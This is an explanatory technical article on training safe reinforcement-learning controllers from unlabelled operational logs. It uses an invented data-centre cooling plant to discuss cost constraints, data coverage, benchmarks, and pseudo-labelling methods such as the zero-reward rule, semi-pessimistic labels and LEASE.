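# Using Unlabelled Operational Data in Safe Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control

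## What operational logs record and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for finding a control policy, a rule that picks an action for each state of a system. Usually the computer tries actions, observes the results and adjusts the rule. In safety-critical systems, such as chemical reactors, vehicles, infusion pumps and cooling plants, a bad action can injure people or wreck equipment, so few operators would let a learning algorithm experiment on them. Many of these systems do keep operational logs, which record their states and actions in ordinary use, often over years, but do not label any of them as good or bad, safe or unsafe. Safe reinforcement learning from unlabelled logs means trying to train a policy on these records with the help of a small number of human judgments.

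### A cooling plant with a year of records

The running example is an invented cooling plant that keeps a hall of computer servers at a tolerable temperature. Once a minute, its control system records the state (air and water temperatures, server load and the weather outside) and the action (fan speeds and valve positions). A year of logs contains 525,600 transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state one minute later. The engineers divide the year into four-hour episodes, which gives 2,190 trajectories of 240 steps. A senior operator needs five minutes to look over the plots of one episode and decide whether the plant ran safely. She has time for 200 episodes, which takes about 17 hours and covers 9 per cent of the year. Reviewing all 2,190 would take her 182.5 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Labelling every minute separately would take 1,460 hours, even at ten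 seconds each.

The owner could ignore the log and let an algorithm learn on the running plant. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) warns that doing this in the company's data centres could breach service requirements and cause unsafe temperatures. Meta trained its policy in a simulator instead, which is sensible when a good simulator is available, but good simulators are expensive. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes model building for batch processes as slow and costly, and reports repeated trouble with plant-model mismatch, the gap between a model and the equipment it represents. This gap can also develop after the model is finished, for instance as a catalyst loses its activity. Data centres have a similar problem because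 server loads and positions change often, which changes the temperature field in the room, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on operational data and ran it in a production data centre.

The log remains, but the engineers still have to define what counts as safe. A temperature alarm covers only part of this. The operator in the example also objects to compressors that switch on and off every few minutes, and to an afternoon when the last spare chiller ran flat out with nothing in reserve, yet she accepts a short peak during a planned test. Turning all of that into a formula that gives a number for every minute is a project in itself. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) identifies this as the difficulty, since a benchmark comes with its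 cost function but a practitioner has to write one. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) goes further and claims that both rewards and costs are rarely observable in real domains. That is too strong for the cooling plant, where an electricity meter supplies most of the reward, but the engineers do lack the safety costs.

### The problem in formal terms

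Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$ that measures the harm at each step, and a cost budget $b$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Over an episode of $T$ steps its expected return and expected cost are

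$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b .$$

Some authors discount later steps by a factor $\gamma < 1$, which changes little here. In the cooling plant, the reward could be the electricity saved. The cost could be 1 for each minute the operator would call dangerous and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 20 such minutes per episode.

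The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a severe episode. Suppose a policy runs nineteen episodes with no dangerous minutes and then overheats the hall for 200 minutes in the twentieth. Its expected cost is 10, comfortably within budget. Bloor and colleagues note in a footnote that constraints in expectation are typically insufficient for most engineering systems, and they instead limit the probability of leaving the permitted states at each time step. Gong and colleagues and Haroon and Fleming all constrain the average, so a policy could meet their definition of safety and still be unacceptable to a plant engineer.

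Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying actions on the system. The dataset normally contains rewards, and datasets for safe reinforcement learning normally contain costs as well. The operational log contains only $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Its actions came from the behaviour policy, which in the cooling plant is a mixture of several operators with different habits and an automatic controller that runs at night.

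The simplest thing to do with such a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions it contains by minimising

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

For continuous actions such as fan speeds, and a policy with fixed variance, behaviour cloning amounts to minimising the squared difference between the policy's mean action and the recorded one. The formula includes neither reward nor cost, so the clone copies the behaviour policy's mistakes as well as its good decisions.

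The safety of a cloned policy depends on which trajectories it learns from. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) cloned policies for simulated robots from all recorded trajectories, and then from only those that had stayed within the cost limit. On a running robot with a speed limit, the first policy incurred 13.1 times the permitted cost and the second 0.54 times. Reward, on a scale where 1 is the best return recorded for the task, fell from 0.97 to 0.88. On simulated driving, average reward fell further, from 0.42 to 0.18. Cloning only the safe trajectories therefore produces a reasonable policy, though often an overly cautious one. But someone has to judge every trajectory first, and nobody has the 182.5 hours this would take for the cooling plant.

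### What the expert can supply

The 17 hours can go toward different kinds of labels. A binary safety label is a yes-or-no answer about one trajectory or one segment (a short clip cut from a trajectory). Haroon and Fleming use 200 such labels, each recording whether a whole episode exceeded its budget. Gong and colleagues label segments and shrink the budget in proportion to the segment's length, so a half-hour segment from the cooling plant would have a budget of 20 × 30/240 = 2.5 dangerous minutes. This rule is stricter than the budget for the whole episode. If every segment in an episode passes, the episode passes too, but an episode with 12 dangerous minutes in a row is within its budget of 20 and still contains a segment that fails.

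A preference is a judgment that one of two segments is better or safer, without saying by how much. People tend to find this easier than giving a verdict on a single segment. If the operator needs one minute to compare two half-hour clips, she can make about 1,000 comparisons in her 17 hours. She needs to know beforehand which quality to compare. Haroon and Fleming ask which clip is safer, while Gong and colleagues ask which clip does the task better and rely on the binary labels for safety. Gong and colleagues use up to 10,000 pairs in their simulated tests, and at one minute per pair the operator would need 167 hours for the preferences alone. Haroon and Fleming need 200 labels for their guarantee, in addition to the comparisons that train their scoring model.

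A non-preferred trajectory is one that somebody has set aside as an example of unsafe behaviour. A plant that keeps an incident book can collect a few of them with an hour's work, which may make the book the easiest source of safety judgments. But an episode missing from the book may have been safe, or it may have been a near miss that nobody saw.

A comparison carries an order and no magnitude, and to train on it a model has to turn scores into a probability of being chosen. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In Haroon and Fleming's version a neural network assigns a safety score $V(s)$ to each state. For a pair in which the expert found segment $\sigma^+$ safer than $\sigma^-$, both of length $H$, the model compares the summed scores:

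$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{H} V(s_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} V(s_t^-), \qquad P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad L = -\log P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-).$$

In a simplified example with two three-minute clips, the network scores the minutes of clip A at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, a total of 0.6, and those of clip B at 0.1, −0.6 and −0.9, a total of −1.4. The difference is 2.0, so the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the operator calls A safer. The loss is 0.13 if she does and 2.13 if she picks B, in which case training will change the scores much more.

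The arithmetic also shows two limits of preference data. First, the loss depends only on the sums of the scores, so scores of 0, 0.6 and 0 for clip A would have fitted the operator's answer equally well, and one comparison is not enough to identify the minute that worried her. Comparisons between other clips that share some of these states narrow this down, though never completely, so Haroon and Fleming average the scores over whole trajectories before relying on them. Second, comparisons alone cannot determine the budget. Because the clips have equal length, adding 5 to the score of every state leaves the differences between their totals unchanged. Even a correct ranking of every clip in the log does not show which clips are acceptable, since the safer of two clips may still be dangerous. Setting the budget therefore requires at least some yes-or-no answers.

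### Coverage

Labels are only one of the two things a log can lack. Even with a correct cost on every minute, the log contains evidence about what the operators did and very little about what they avoided. The standard measure of this gap compares two distributions. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the visitation distribution of a policy, the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of that same pair in the data. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the concentrability coefficient of the policy as the largest ratio between them:

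$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} .$$

Coverage is good when this number is small. It is unbounded as soon as the policy does something, anywhere, that the data never contain.

A simplified model of the cooling plant has two states, a warm hall and a cool hall, and two fan settings, fast and slow. The operators always run the fans fast when the hall is warm. A candidate policy saves electricity by running the fans slowly most of the time, so the hall gets warm more often. The example also makes the generous assumption that somebody has labelled every minute of the log.

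| State and action | Share of the log | Share under the new policy | Ratio | Average cost per minute in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hall, fast fans | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Cool hall, slow fans | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| Warm hall, fast fans | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Warm hall, slow fans | 0 | 0.20 | unbounded | no data |

The new policy spends a fifth of its time in the last row, with slow fans in a warm hall. If that were harmless, the policy's cost would be 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 per minute, or 2.4 over a 240-minute episode. If every such minute were dangerous, the cost would be 0.21 per minute, or 50.4 per episode, against a budget of 20. Both figures fit all 525,600 records perfectly, and another ten years of logs from the same operators would not show which is right. A neural network will still produce an estimate. If it applies the 0.1 from the other warm row, the estimate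 is 7.2 per episode and the policy looks safe.

In a real value-learning algorithm the damage spreads further than the one empty row. Such algorithms estimate the future cost of an action from the immediate cost plus the estimated future cost of whatever the policy does next:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The log records slow fans in a cool hall 157,680 times, but never slow fans in a warm hall. Slow fans sometimes let a cool hall become warm, and the new policy then keeps them slow, so the estimate for the well-documented pair depends partly on a guess about the undocumented one. Optimisation makes the error worse because, among many candidate policies, it favours those whose costs the model happens to underestimate.

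*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem about the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. If the coefficient is finite, the number of samples that is enough to learn a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to it. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient cannot be computed exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. Engineers therefore cannot simply check which case they are in.

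A safety constraint makes the requirement harder to meet. Many algorithms handle the budget with a penalty weight on cost, which they raise when the current policy's estimated cost exceeds $b$ and lower when it falls below. Each adjustment needs a cost estimate for the current policy, even when that policy is only partly trained. Ko and colleagues observe that the data may cover the final policy but not these intermediate ones, in which case the algorithm adjusts the weight using unreliable estimates. Their algorithm avoids this by optimising over visitation distributions that the data support, and its guarantee requires the data to cover only an optimal policy.

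Good operators make these gaps worse by avoiding actions they believe are dangerous, such as running fans slowly in a warm hall. The log therefore has the least data where evidence of danger would be most useful. Other actions are missing because nobody thought of them, though they would have been cheap and harmless, and we cannot distinguish the two kinds of gap from the log alone. This analysis assumes that the plant stays as it was during the year of records. New servers or a drifting sensor would add other kinds of distribution shift.

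### The standard benchmark

Researchers mostly compare methods for this problem on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, none of which involves an industrial plant. Twenty-one tasks come from SafetyGymnasium, where simple wheeled or gliding robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards, and legged or swimming robots move under a speed limit. Eight come from BulletSafetyGym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle within limits. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

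Each method trains for three cost budgets per episode: 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium. A policy's normalised cost is the cost it incurs divided by its budget, and the policy counts as safe if the result is below 1. The published figure is an average over the three budgets, three random seeds and twenty test episodes, so it can hide a violation of one budget. On one drone task, Gong and colleagues' method has a normalised cost of 1.34 under the tightest budget but still counts as safe, because its results under the looser two bring the average down to 0.72. Haroon and Fleming test against one budget per task and report raw costs, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

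Unlike an operational log, the DSRL data were deliberately generated to range from cautious to reckless behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several safe-learning algorithms under many cost limits, pooled the trajectories, and filtered out those that crowded the same region of reward and cost. A year of competent operation would cluster in a small part of that range. In *D4RL* (2020), the general benchmark whose format DSRL follows, Fu and colleagues had already criticised existing test data for coming only from partially trained agents, and had added data from hand-designed controllers and human demonstrators. DSRL's filters can discard part of the range or corrupt some labels, which imitates a poorer log to some degree.

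DSRL and operational logs differ even more in their labels. Every step in DSRL has a cost computed from a known function. Researchers who study missing labels hide these costs, then use the same function in place of an expert. Haroon and Fleming say they do this to keep labelling errors out of a study of the algorithm. Gong and colleagues generate preferences from DSRL's true rewards and safety labels from its true costs, and add a smaller test with human judges on two simulated driving tasks. Unlike the function, the operator of the cooling plant may tire, contradict herself, or judge by a different quantity from the one used to evaluate the policy.

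The benchmark is hard even when every step is labelled with its true cost. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, one value-based method incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost on a car task, but was so cautious on the driving tasks that its average reward fell below the lowest return on record. They attribute such swings to the difficulty of estimating a policy's safety from fixed data. They also ask other researchers to contribute real-world datasets.

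The engineers at the cooling plant can use the operator's 17 hours in five ways. They can train a model on the episodes she has judged, let it estimate labels for the rest of the year, and assume the worse case where it is uncertain. If they have only a handful of trajectories that she knows are unsafe, they can train a policy to avoid what these have in common. They can also score whole trajectories, keep the high-scoring ones, use her 200 answers to put an upper limit on the share of those that are unsafe, and train a policy to imitate them. A fourth option is to write her preferences and labels directly into the policy's training loss, without a separate model of reward or cost. Finally, they can add knowledge that no log contains, such as the physics of the hall or a safety filter that checks each action before it reaches the fans.

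## Estimating the missing labels cautiously

The best argument for keeping the unlabelled minutes in the cooling plant's log is that they still record what the plant did next. A human has to judge only the immediate part of an action's future cost. The rest depends on how often each action leads to each next state, which a learner can estimate from the raw log. Suppose a chiller trips about once in 20,000 minutes. The operator's 200 judged episodes cover 48,000 minutes and would include two or three trips, while the full year would include about 26. Engineers who trained only on the judged episodes would throw away nine tenths of their evidence about what happens after a trip.

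The alternative is to keep the whole log and let a model fill in pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model predicts for data nobody labelled. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on the benefit. Their algorithm estimates rewards from $N_1$ labelled trajectories, applies the estimate to $N_2$ unlabelled ones and learns a policy from all of them. With trajectories of $H$ steps and a model with $d$ features, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

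$$H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_1}} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_2}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term comes from errors in the reward and the second from errors about consequences. If episodes become twice as long, the first term doubles and the second grows 5.7 times, so the unlabelled data reduce the term that suffers most from long episodes. The first term does not contain $N_2$ at all. Ten more years of unlabelled logs would do nothing for it. The bound also requires data that are well spread over all the model's features, which is a lot to ask of a plant that careful people run.

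### Zero reward for everything

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward often worked better than the more obvious method of training a reward model on the labelled data and using it to label the rest. They rescaled rewards so that the lowest was zero, then ran an ordinary offline learner on the combined data. Many of the labels this rule assigns are false. In their robot data for several tasks, around 60 per cent of the unlabelled data had succeeded at the task in question, but the rule still came close to the results with true rewards.

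Their explanation is a lower bound on the return of the learned policy $\pi$, relative to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ of the combined data:

$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_\beta) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{improvement}.$$

Sampling error comes from seeing each state only a few times. It shrinks as the pool grows, and it increases with the distribution shift between the learned policy and the data, so a broad pool helps twice. The price is the reward bias,

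$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[\mu(s,a)-d^\pi(s,a)\big]\,\Delta r(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ and $d^\pi$ are again the shares of each state-action pair in the data and under the policy, and $\Delta r$ is the true reward minus the reward in the training data. Take a pair with a true reward of 0.8, for which a quarter of the records have labels. With zeros in the other three quarters, the pooled average is 0.2, so $\Delta r$ is 0.6.

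Under the zero rule, $\Delta r$ is never negative. In states that the learned policy visits more often than the data does, the bracket is negative and the error reduces the bias, because the policy receives more reward there than its training data indicated. A reward model errs in both directions, and optimisation favours policies that visit the states whose reward it overestimates. The zero rule can therefore outperform a reward model that is right on average, even though the rule is wrong almost everywhere. The bias grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the sampling error in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so a large pool helps more on long tasks.

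The bias also causes no loss when the labelled records are a random sample of all the records, because every average reward then shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from the D4RL benchmark. A random policy scores 0 and an expert one scores 100. Each run used 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones.

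| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero reward | Zero reward, reweighted | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
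| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The zero rule scored higher than training on the labelled data alone in five of the seven combinations. The two failures have different causes. With medium labelled data and a random pool, the zero rule lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, but true rewards raised it to 38.9, so the false labels caused the drop. With expert labelled data and a medium pool, true rewards gave the same poor score as zeros, so the added data caused the failure. The reweighted version fixed both failures by keeping only unlabelled transitions with a high enough conservative estimate of future reward.

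The gaps were larger in the comparison with reward models. On two maze tasks for a four-legged robot, a learned reward model scored 0 on both, while the zero rule scored 82.7 and 33.1. Yu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on so few labels generalises badly. But the reward model did better on a door-closing task, where it led to success in 99.3 per cent of attempts, against 12.3 per cent for the zero rule.

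### Why the rule fails for costs

The engineers at the cooling plant are missing cost labels, but Yu and colleagues' theorem is about rewards. The conclusions about costs below are therefore inferred from the theorem and are not their results.

Replacing missing labels with zero is cautious for a non-negative reward, because zero is the lowest value it can take, but for a cost it assumes the best case. A trajectory of 1,000 steps with a true cost of 0.05 per step has a total cost of 50, twice a budget of 25. If all its labels are missing and are set to zero, the recorded total is 0 and the trajectory looks perfectly safe. These errors always underestimate the cost, so a learner that looks for high reward within the budget will prefer the states where nobody recorded any harm.

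Applied literally to costs, the rule means replacing each missing label with the highest possible cost. If that is 1 per step, every unlabelled trajectory of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 1,000 and exceeds the budget, even if nothing went wrong. This pessimism makes a constraint unusable once every policy appears to exceed the budget, because no policy can then be chosen. It is tolerable in an objective, where a policy with an underestimated return can still be the best one available.

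Filling in missing costs with either zeros or the maximum still gives misleading estimates when part of the log is labelled. If the operator's 200 labelled episodes (9.1 per cent of the log) are a random sample with a cost on every step, filling the rest with zeros makes a policy with a true cost of 50 appear to have a cost of 4.6. The engineers could correct for this by scaling the budget down by the same factor, from 25 to 2.3, and the policy would then fail, as it should. But if the operator had first labelled episodes that set off an alarm, the labelled share would differ from state to state and no single correction would work. If the engineers filled in the maximum instead, even a harmless policy would appear to have a cost of 909.

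A useful pseudo-label for cost has to be pessimistic by a small and justified amount. This requires a model and a realistic estimate of its error.

### A lower bound in place of zero

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives such a construction for rewards. Pessimism in offline learning means using a lower confidence bound on reward, or an upper bound on cost, where data are thin. The usual version applies it to the estimated future return, which the learner computes in many rounds, each built on the last. A fully pessimistic method therefore needs a bound in every round, and all of them must hold at once. Correcting for $K$ rounds by making each bound $K$ times stricter soon makes the estimates far too low. Zhu and colleagues instead bound only the immediate reward, once, before learning starts, and call this semi-pessimism.

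The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a flexible model, in their case a random forest, to predict the reward from state and action, using the labelled data.
2. Fit a linear regression to the forest's errors on the labelled data, with a fixed set of features $g(s,a)$.
3. Fit a second linear regression, with the same features, to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled data.
4. Add the two sets of coefficients to get a reward estimate $\hat R(s,a)$, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

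The standard error and the resulting pseudo-label are

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_L\, g}{n_L}+\frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_U\, g}{n_U}},\qquad \hat R_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-z_{1-\alpha/2}\,\Delta(s,a),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_U$ count the labelled and unlabelled transitions, the matrices $\hat\Sigma$ measure the uncertainty of the two regressions, and $z$ is 1.96 for $\alpha = 0.05$. With a large pool the second fraction almost disappears. The first is small if the forest predicts well, because the regression in step 2 then has only small errors to explain. So unlabelled data can tighten the bound on a reward that nobody measured in them, provided that the forest is good.

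The rest is standard. The learner receives all transitions with their pseudo-labels and runs fitted Q-iteration, an old method that repeatedly regresses the estimated future return on state and action:

$$\hat Q^{(k)}=\arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big\{\hat R_{\text{low}}(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q^{(k-1)}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big\}^2 .$$

The policy then picks the action with the highest $\hat Q^{(K)}$. Zhu and colleagues also give a version that learns a model of the transitions and trains the policy partly on simulated steps.

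Lai and colleagues use a lower bound of the same general kind, cut off at zero. They point out that when labels are scarce, or when the labelled data differ a lot from the pool, the margin exceeds the estimate, so every pseudo-label becomes zero and the method reduces to the rule of Yu and colleagues. For a cost between 0 and 1, the equivalent is an upper bound that rises to 1 everywhere, so the method rejects everything.

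If the margin added to a cost estimate is too wide, a harmless trajectory can fail. Suppose the budget is 25 over 1,000 steps, and a model estimates the cost per step at 0.05 for a harmful trajectory and 0.01 for a harmless one, each with a standard error of 0.01. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives totals of 69.6 and 29.6, so both exceed the budget, although the harmless one's true cost is about 10. If the standard error falls to 0.005, which takes roughly four times as many labels or a better forest, the totals become 59.8 and 19.8, and only the harmful trajectory fails.

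### What the guarantee requires

The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best policy. Write $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that still matter after discounting. For fitted Q-iteration, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret by a sum of the form

$$2h\,\gamma^K V_{\max} \;+\; 2h^2\alpha\, R_{\max} \;+\; c\,h^2\sqrt{B_L^*}\;\big\|R-\hat R_{\text{low}}\big\| \;+\; c\,h^2\, V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{B_D}{n_L+n_U}} .$$

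The first term vanishes with enough iterations, and the last with enough data, labelled or unlabelled. The third term is the error of the reward estimate on the labelled data, and it dominates once the pool is very large. It shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of labels. Under the zero rule, the same error never falls below a constant, which is Zhu and colleagues' main theoretical objection to the rule.

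The second term covers the cases in which the lower bound fails and the pseudo-label is too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and the conventional $\alpha = 0.05$, it equals 1,000. No policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee is empty at this setting, though the method is still a sensible heuristic. Bringing the term down to 1 requires an $\alpha$ of 0.00005, which raises $z$ from 1.96 to about 4.1 and more than doubles the margin. Zhu and colleagues do say that $\alpha$ must go to zero as the sample grows.

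The constants $B_L^*$ and $B_D$ are concentrability coefficients, and the semi-coverage condition requires both to be finite:

$$B_L^*=\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_L(s,a)}<\infty,\qquad B_D=\sup_{\pi,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_{L\cup U}(s,a)}<\infty .$$

The labelled data must cover what the best policy $\pi^*$ does, and the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover what any policy might do. Zhu and colleagues argue that the second condition is more likely to hold as the pool grows. Their argument works if the pool contains some exploration, but the cooling plant's operators never ran slow fans in a warm hall, so the second coefficient is infinite.

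Their remedy is a second penalty, for uncertainty about transitions. The combined data then need only cover the best policy, but the method has to solve the harder estimation problem that semi-pessimism was meant to avoid. In their simulations, the simpler method did better when the unlabelled data came from something close to random exploration, and the doubly penalised one did better when the data came from a nearly optimal policy. A log from competent operators is much more like data from a nearly optimal policy.

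### Tests on a grid, on robots and on a patient's data

The smallest experiment uses a three-by-three grid in which the learner can stay or move in four directions and has to reach a corner within two steps. Zhu and colleagues generated 120 labelled transitions with a mostly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random, and the unlabelled transitions by random exploration. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Semi-pessimistic labels clearly outperformed plain pseudo-labels, which have no safety margin. The advantage faded when the labelled data included more random actions, as expected if the margin matters mainly where labels are scarce. A version with perfect knowledge of the transitions did slightly better still, but its lead shrank quickly as the amount of unlabelled data grew. This supports ignoring uncertainty about transitions when random exploration reaches every cell.

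The next tests used three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The labelled demonstrations came from fully trained policies, and the unlabelled data came from the training history of other policies. The semi-pessimistic method had the highest average return in most cases, ahead of using plain pseudo-labels, setting missing rewards to zero, and learning from labelled data alone. Zhu and colleagues left out Provable Data Sharing, an earlier method that is pessimistic about both reward and future return, because its practical version uses a different kind of learner.

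A study of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease prompted the method. Electrodes in the brain deliver pulses that reduce symptoms, and an adaptive device adjusts the pulses to the patient's signals. The study's device recorded neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrived only every 120 seconds, so more than 99 per cent of the log had no reward. The cooling plant would have similarly few labels if the operator spent her 17 hours labelling single minutes. At ten seconds each, she would label about 6,000 minutes, or 1.1 per cent of the year.

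Zhu and colleagues fitted two models to recordings from one volunteer, one to the symptom scores and the other to the neural signals. They used these models to simulate five hours and twenty minutes of stimulation that switched at random between 2.3 and 3.1 milliamps in ten-minute blocks. This produced 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. They repeated the simulation 200 times. Rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

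| Method | Average cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Zero-reward rule (lowest estimated reward) | −1205 |
| Labelled data only | −1198 |
| Labelled data only, with a pessimistic reward | −1179 |
| Plain pseudo-labels | −1166 |
| Provable Data Sharing | −1142 |
| Semi-pessimistic pseudo-labels | −1124 |

The semi-pessimistic method did about 6 per cent better than using the labelled data alone. The standard errors are below 2.5, so chance in the simulation does not explain the ranking, but they measure variation between simulated runs and cannot show whether the result would hold for a second patient. The experiment's design also favours the method. Random stimulation gives the broad coverage that semi-coverage requires, and Zhu and colleagues credit it for the lead over Provable Data Sharing. The score measures only slowness of movement and omits side effects, which would be the natural safety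 cost.

It is surprising that the zero-reward rule came last, because labels at regular intervals are close to a random sample, the case in which Yu and colleagues expect no harm from the bias. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the large error in the reward. Another reason may be that their learner, fitted Q-iteration, does not constrain the learned policy to stay near the behaviour policy, whereas the theory behind the rule assumes a conservative learner. Whatever the cause, the rule performed worse than discarding the unlabelled data, so it is a poor default for a medical device.

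### Pseudo-labels for comparisons

All of this assumes a number at each labelled step, but pseudo-labels work for comparisons too. A year of half-hour clips from the cooling plant contains 17,520 clips and about 153 million possible pairs, of which she can judge 1,000. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, choose which of the remaining answers a model may fill in. (They are not the group behind DSRL.)

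LEASE first trains three reward models on the human preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model. For a new pair of segments, each of the three gives a probability that the first is better. The pseudo-label goes to the segment with the higher average probability, and the pair enters the training set only if it passes two tests:

$$\bar P > \kappa_p \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Std}(P_1,P_2,P_3) < \kappa_\tau .$$

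Here $\bar P$ is the average probability of the chosen answer. The experiments set the confidence threshold $\kappa_p$ at 0.85 or 0.95 and the limit on disagreement $\kappa_\tau$ at 0.05 or 0.08. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.05, a pair passes if the three models give probabilities of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96. A pair with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 has a high enough average, 0.88, but is rejected because its standard deviation is 0.13. If all three models give 0.61, the pair fails the confidence test. The reward models are then retrained on the human and selected answers together, and an ordinary offline learner trains the policy.

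LEASE generates its unlabelled pairs by simulating the current policy in a learned transition model, so any errors in the model carry over to the pairs. Someone with real logs could avoid these errors by applying the same two tests to recorded clips instead, but the clips would show only what the operators did.

With 100 human preferences on six robot-locomotion datasets, one offline learner scored an average of 59.4 without LEASE and 64.4 with it, almost matching the 64.5 it reached with 2,000 preferences. A second learner improved much less, from 65.2 to 66.4, compared with 77.9 when it had all 2,000. On three robot-hand tasks, selecting pseudo-labels raised the share that were correct only from 85.4 to 87.4 per cent, leaving about one in eight wrong. More unlabelled data do not solve this problem, because the error bound for the reward model includes the share of wrong pseudo-labels as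 a separate term.

Stricter thresholds give more accurate labels but fewer of them, and Liu, Li and colleagues warn that the narrower data can make the reward model less accurate. The pairs that pass are those on which the models were already confident. In two datasets that included expert behaviour, the second learner scored 94.3 and 91.0 with 2,000 preferences but only 55.9 and 60.2 with LEASE, about the same as without LEASE. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of the expert data. Filtering out uncertain pairs is a particular problem for safety. The models are likely to disagree about a clip in which the hall nearly overheated, so the selection would tend to discard the pairs closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

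The benchmark may also make the method look better than it is. Cutting the human preferences from 100 to 20 lowered the first learner's average only from 64.4 to 63.6, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to the relatively simple rewards in these tasks. An operator who weighs temperature against compressor wear and spare capacity is harder to imitate from 20 answers.

### An objection to so much caution

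Margins and thresholds both keep the learner close to what the labelled data show. In *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) object that an action missing from the data is not necessarily bad. When they removed 60 per cent of the data within a certain range of states from a simulated walking task, the score of a standard conservative learner fell from 93.2 to 2.7. They argue that zero rewards and learned rewards both fail in such cases because both need labelled data with almost full coverage.

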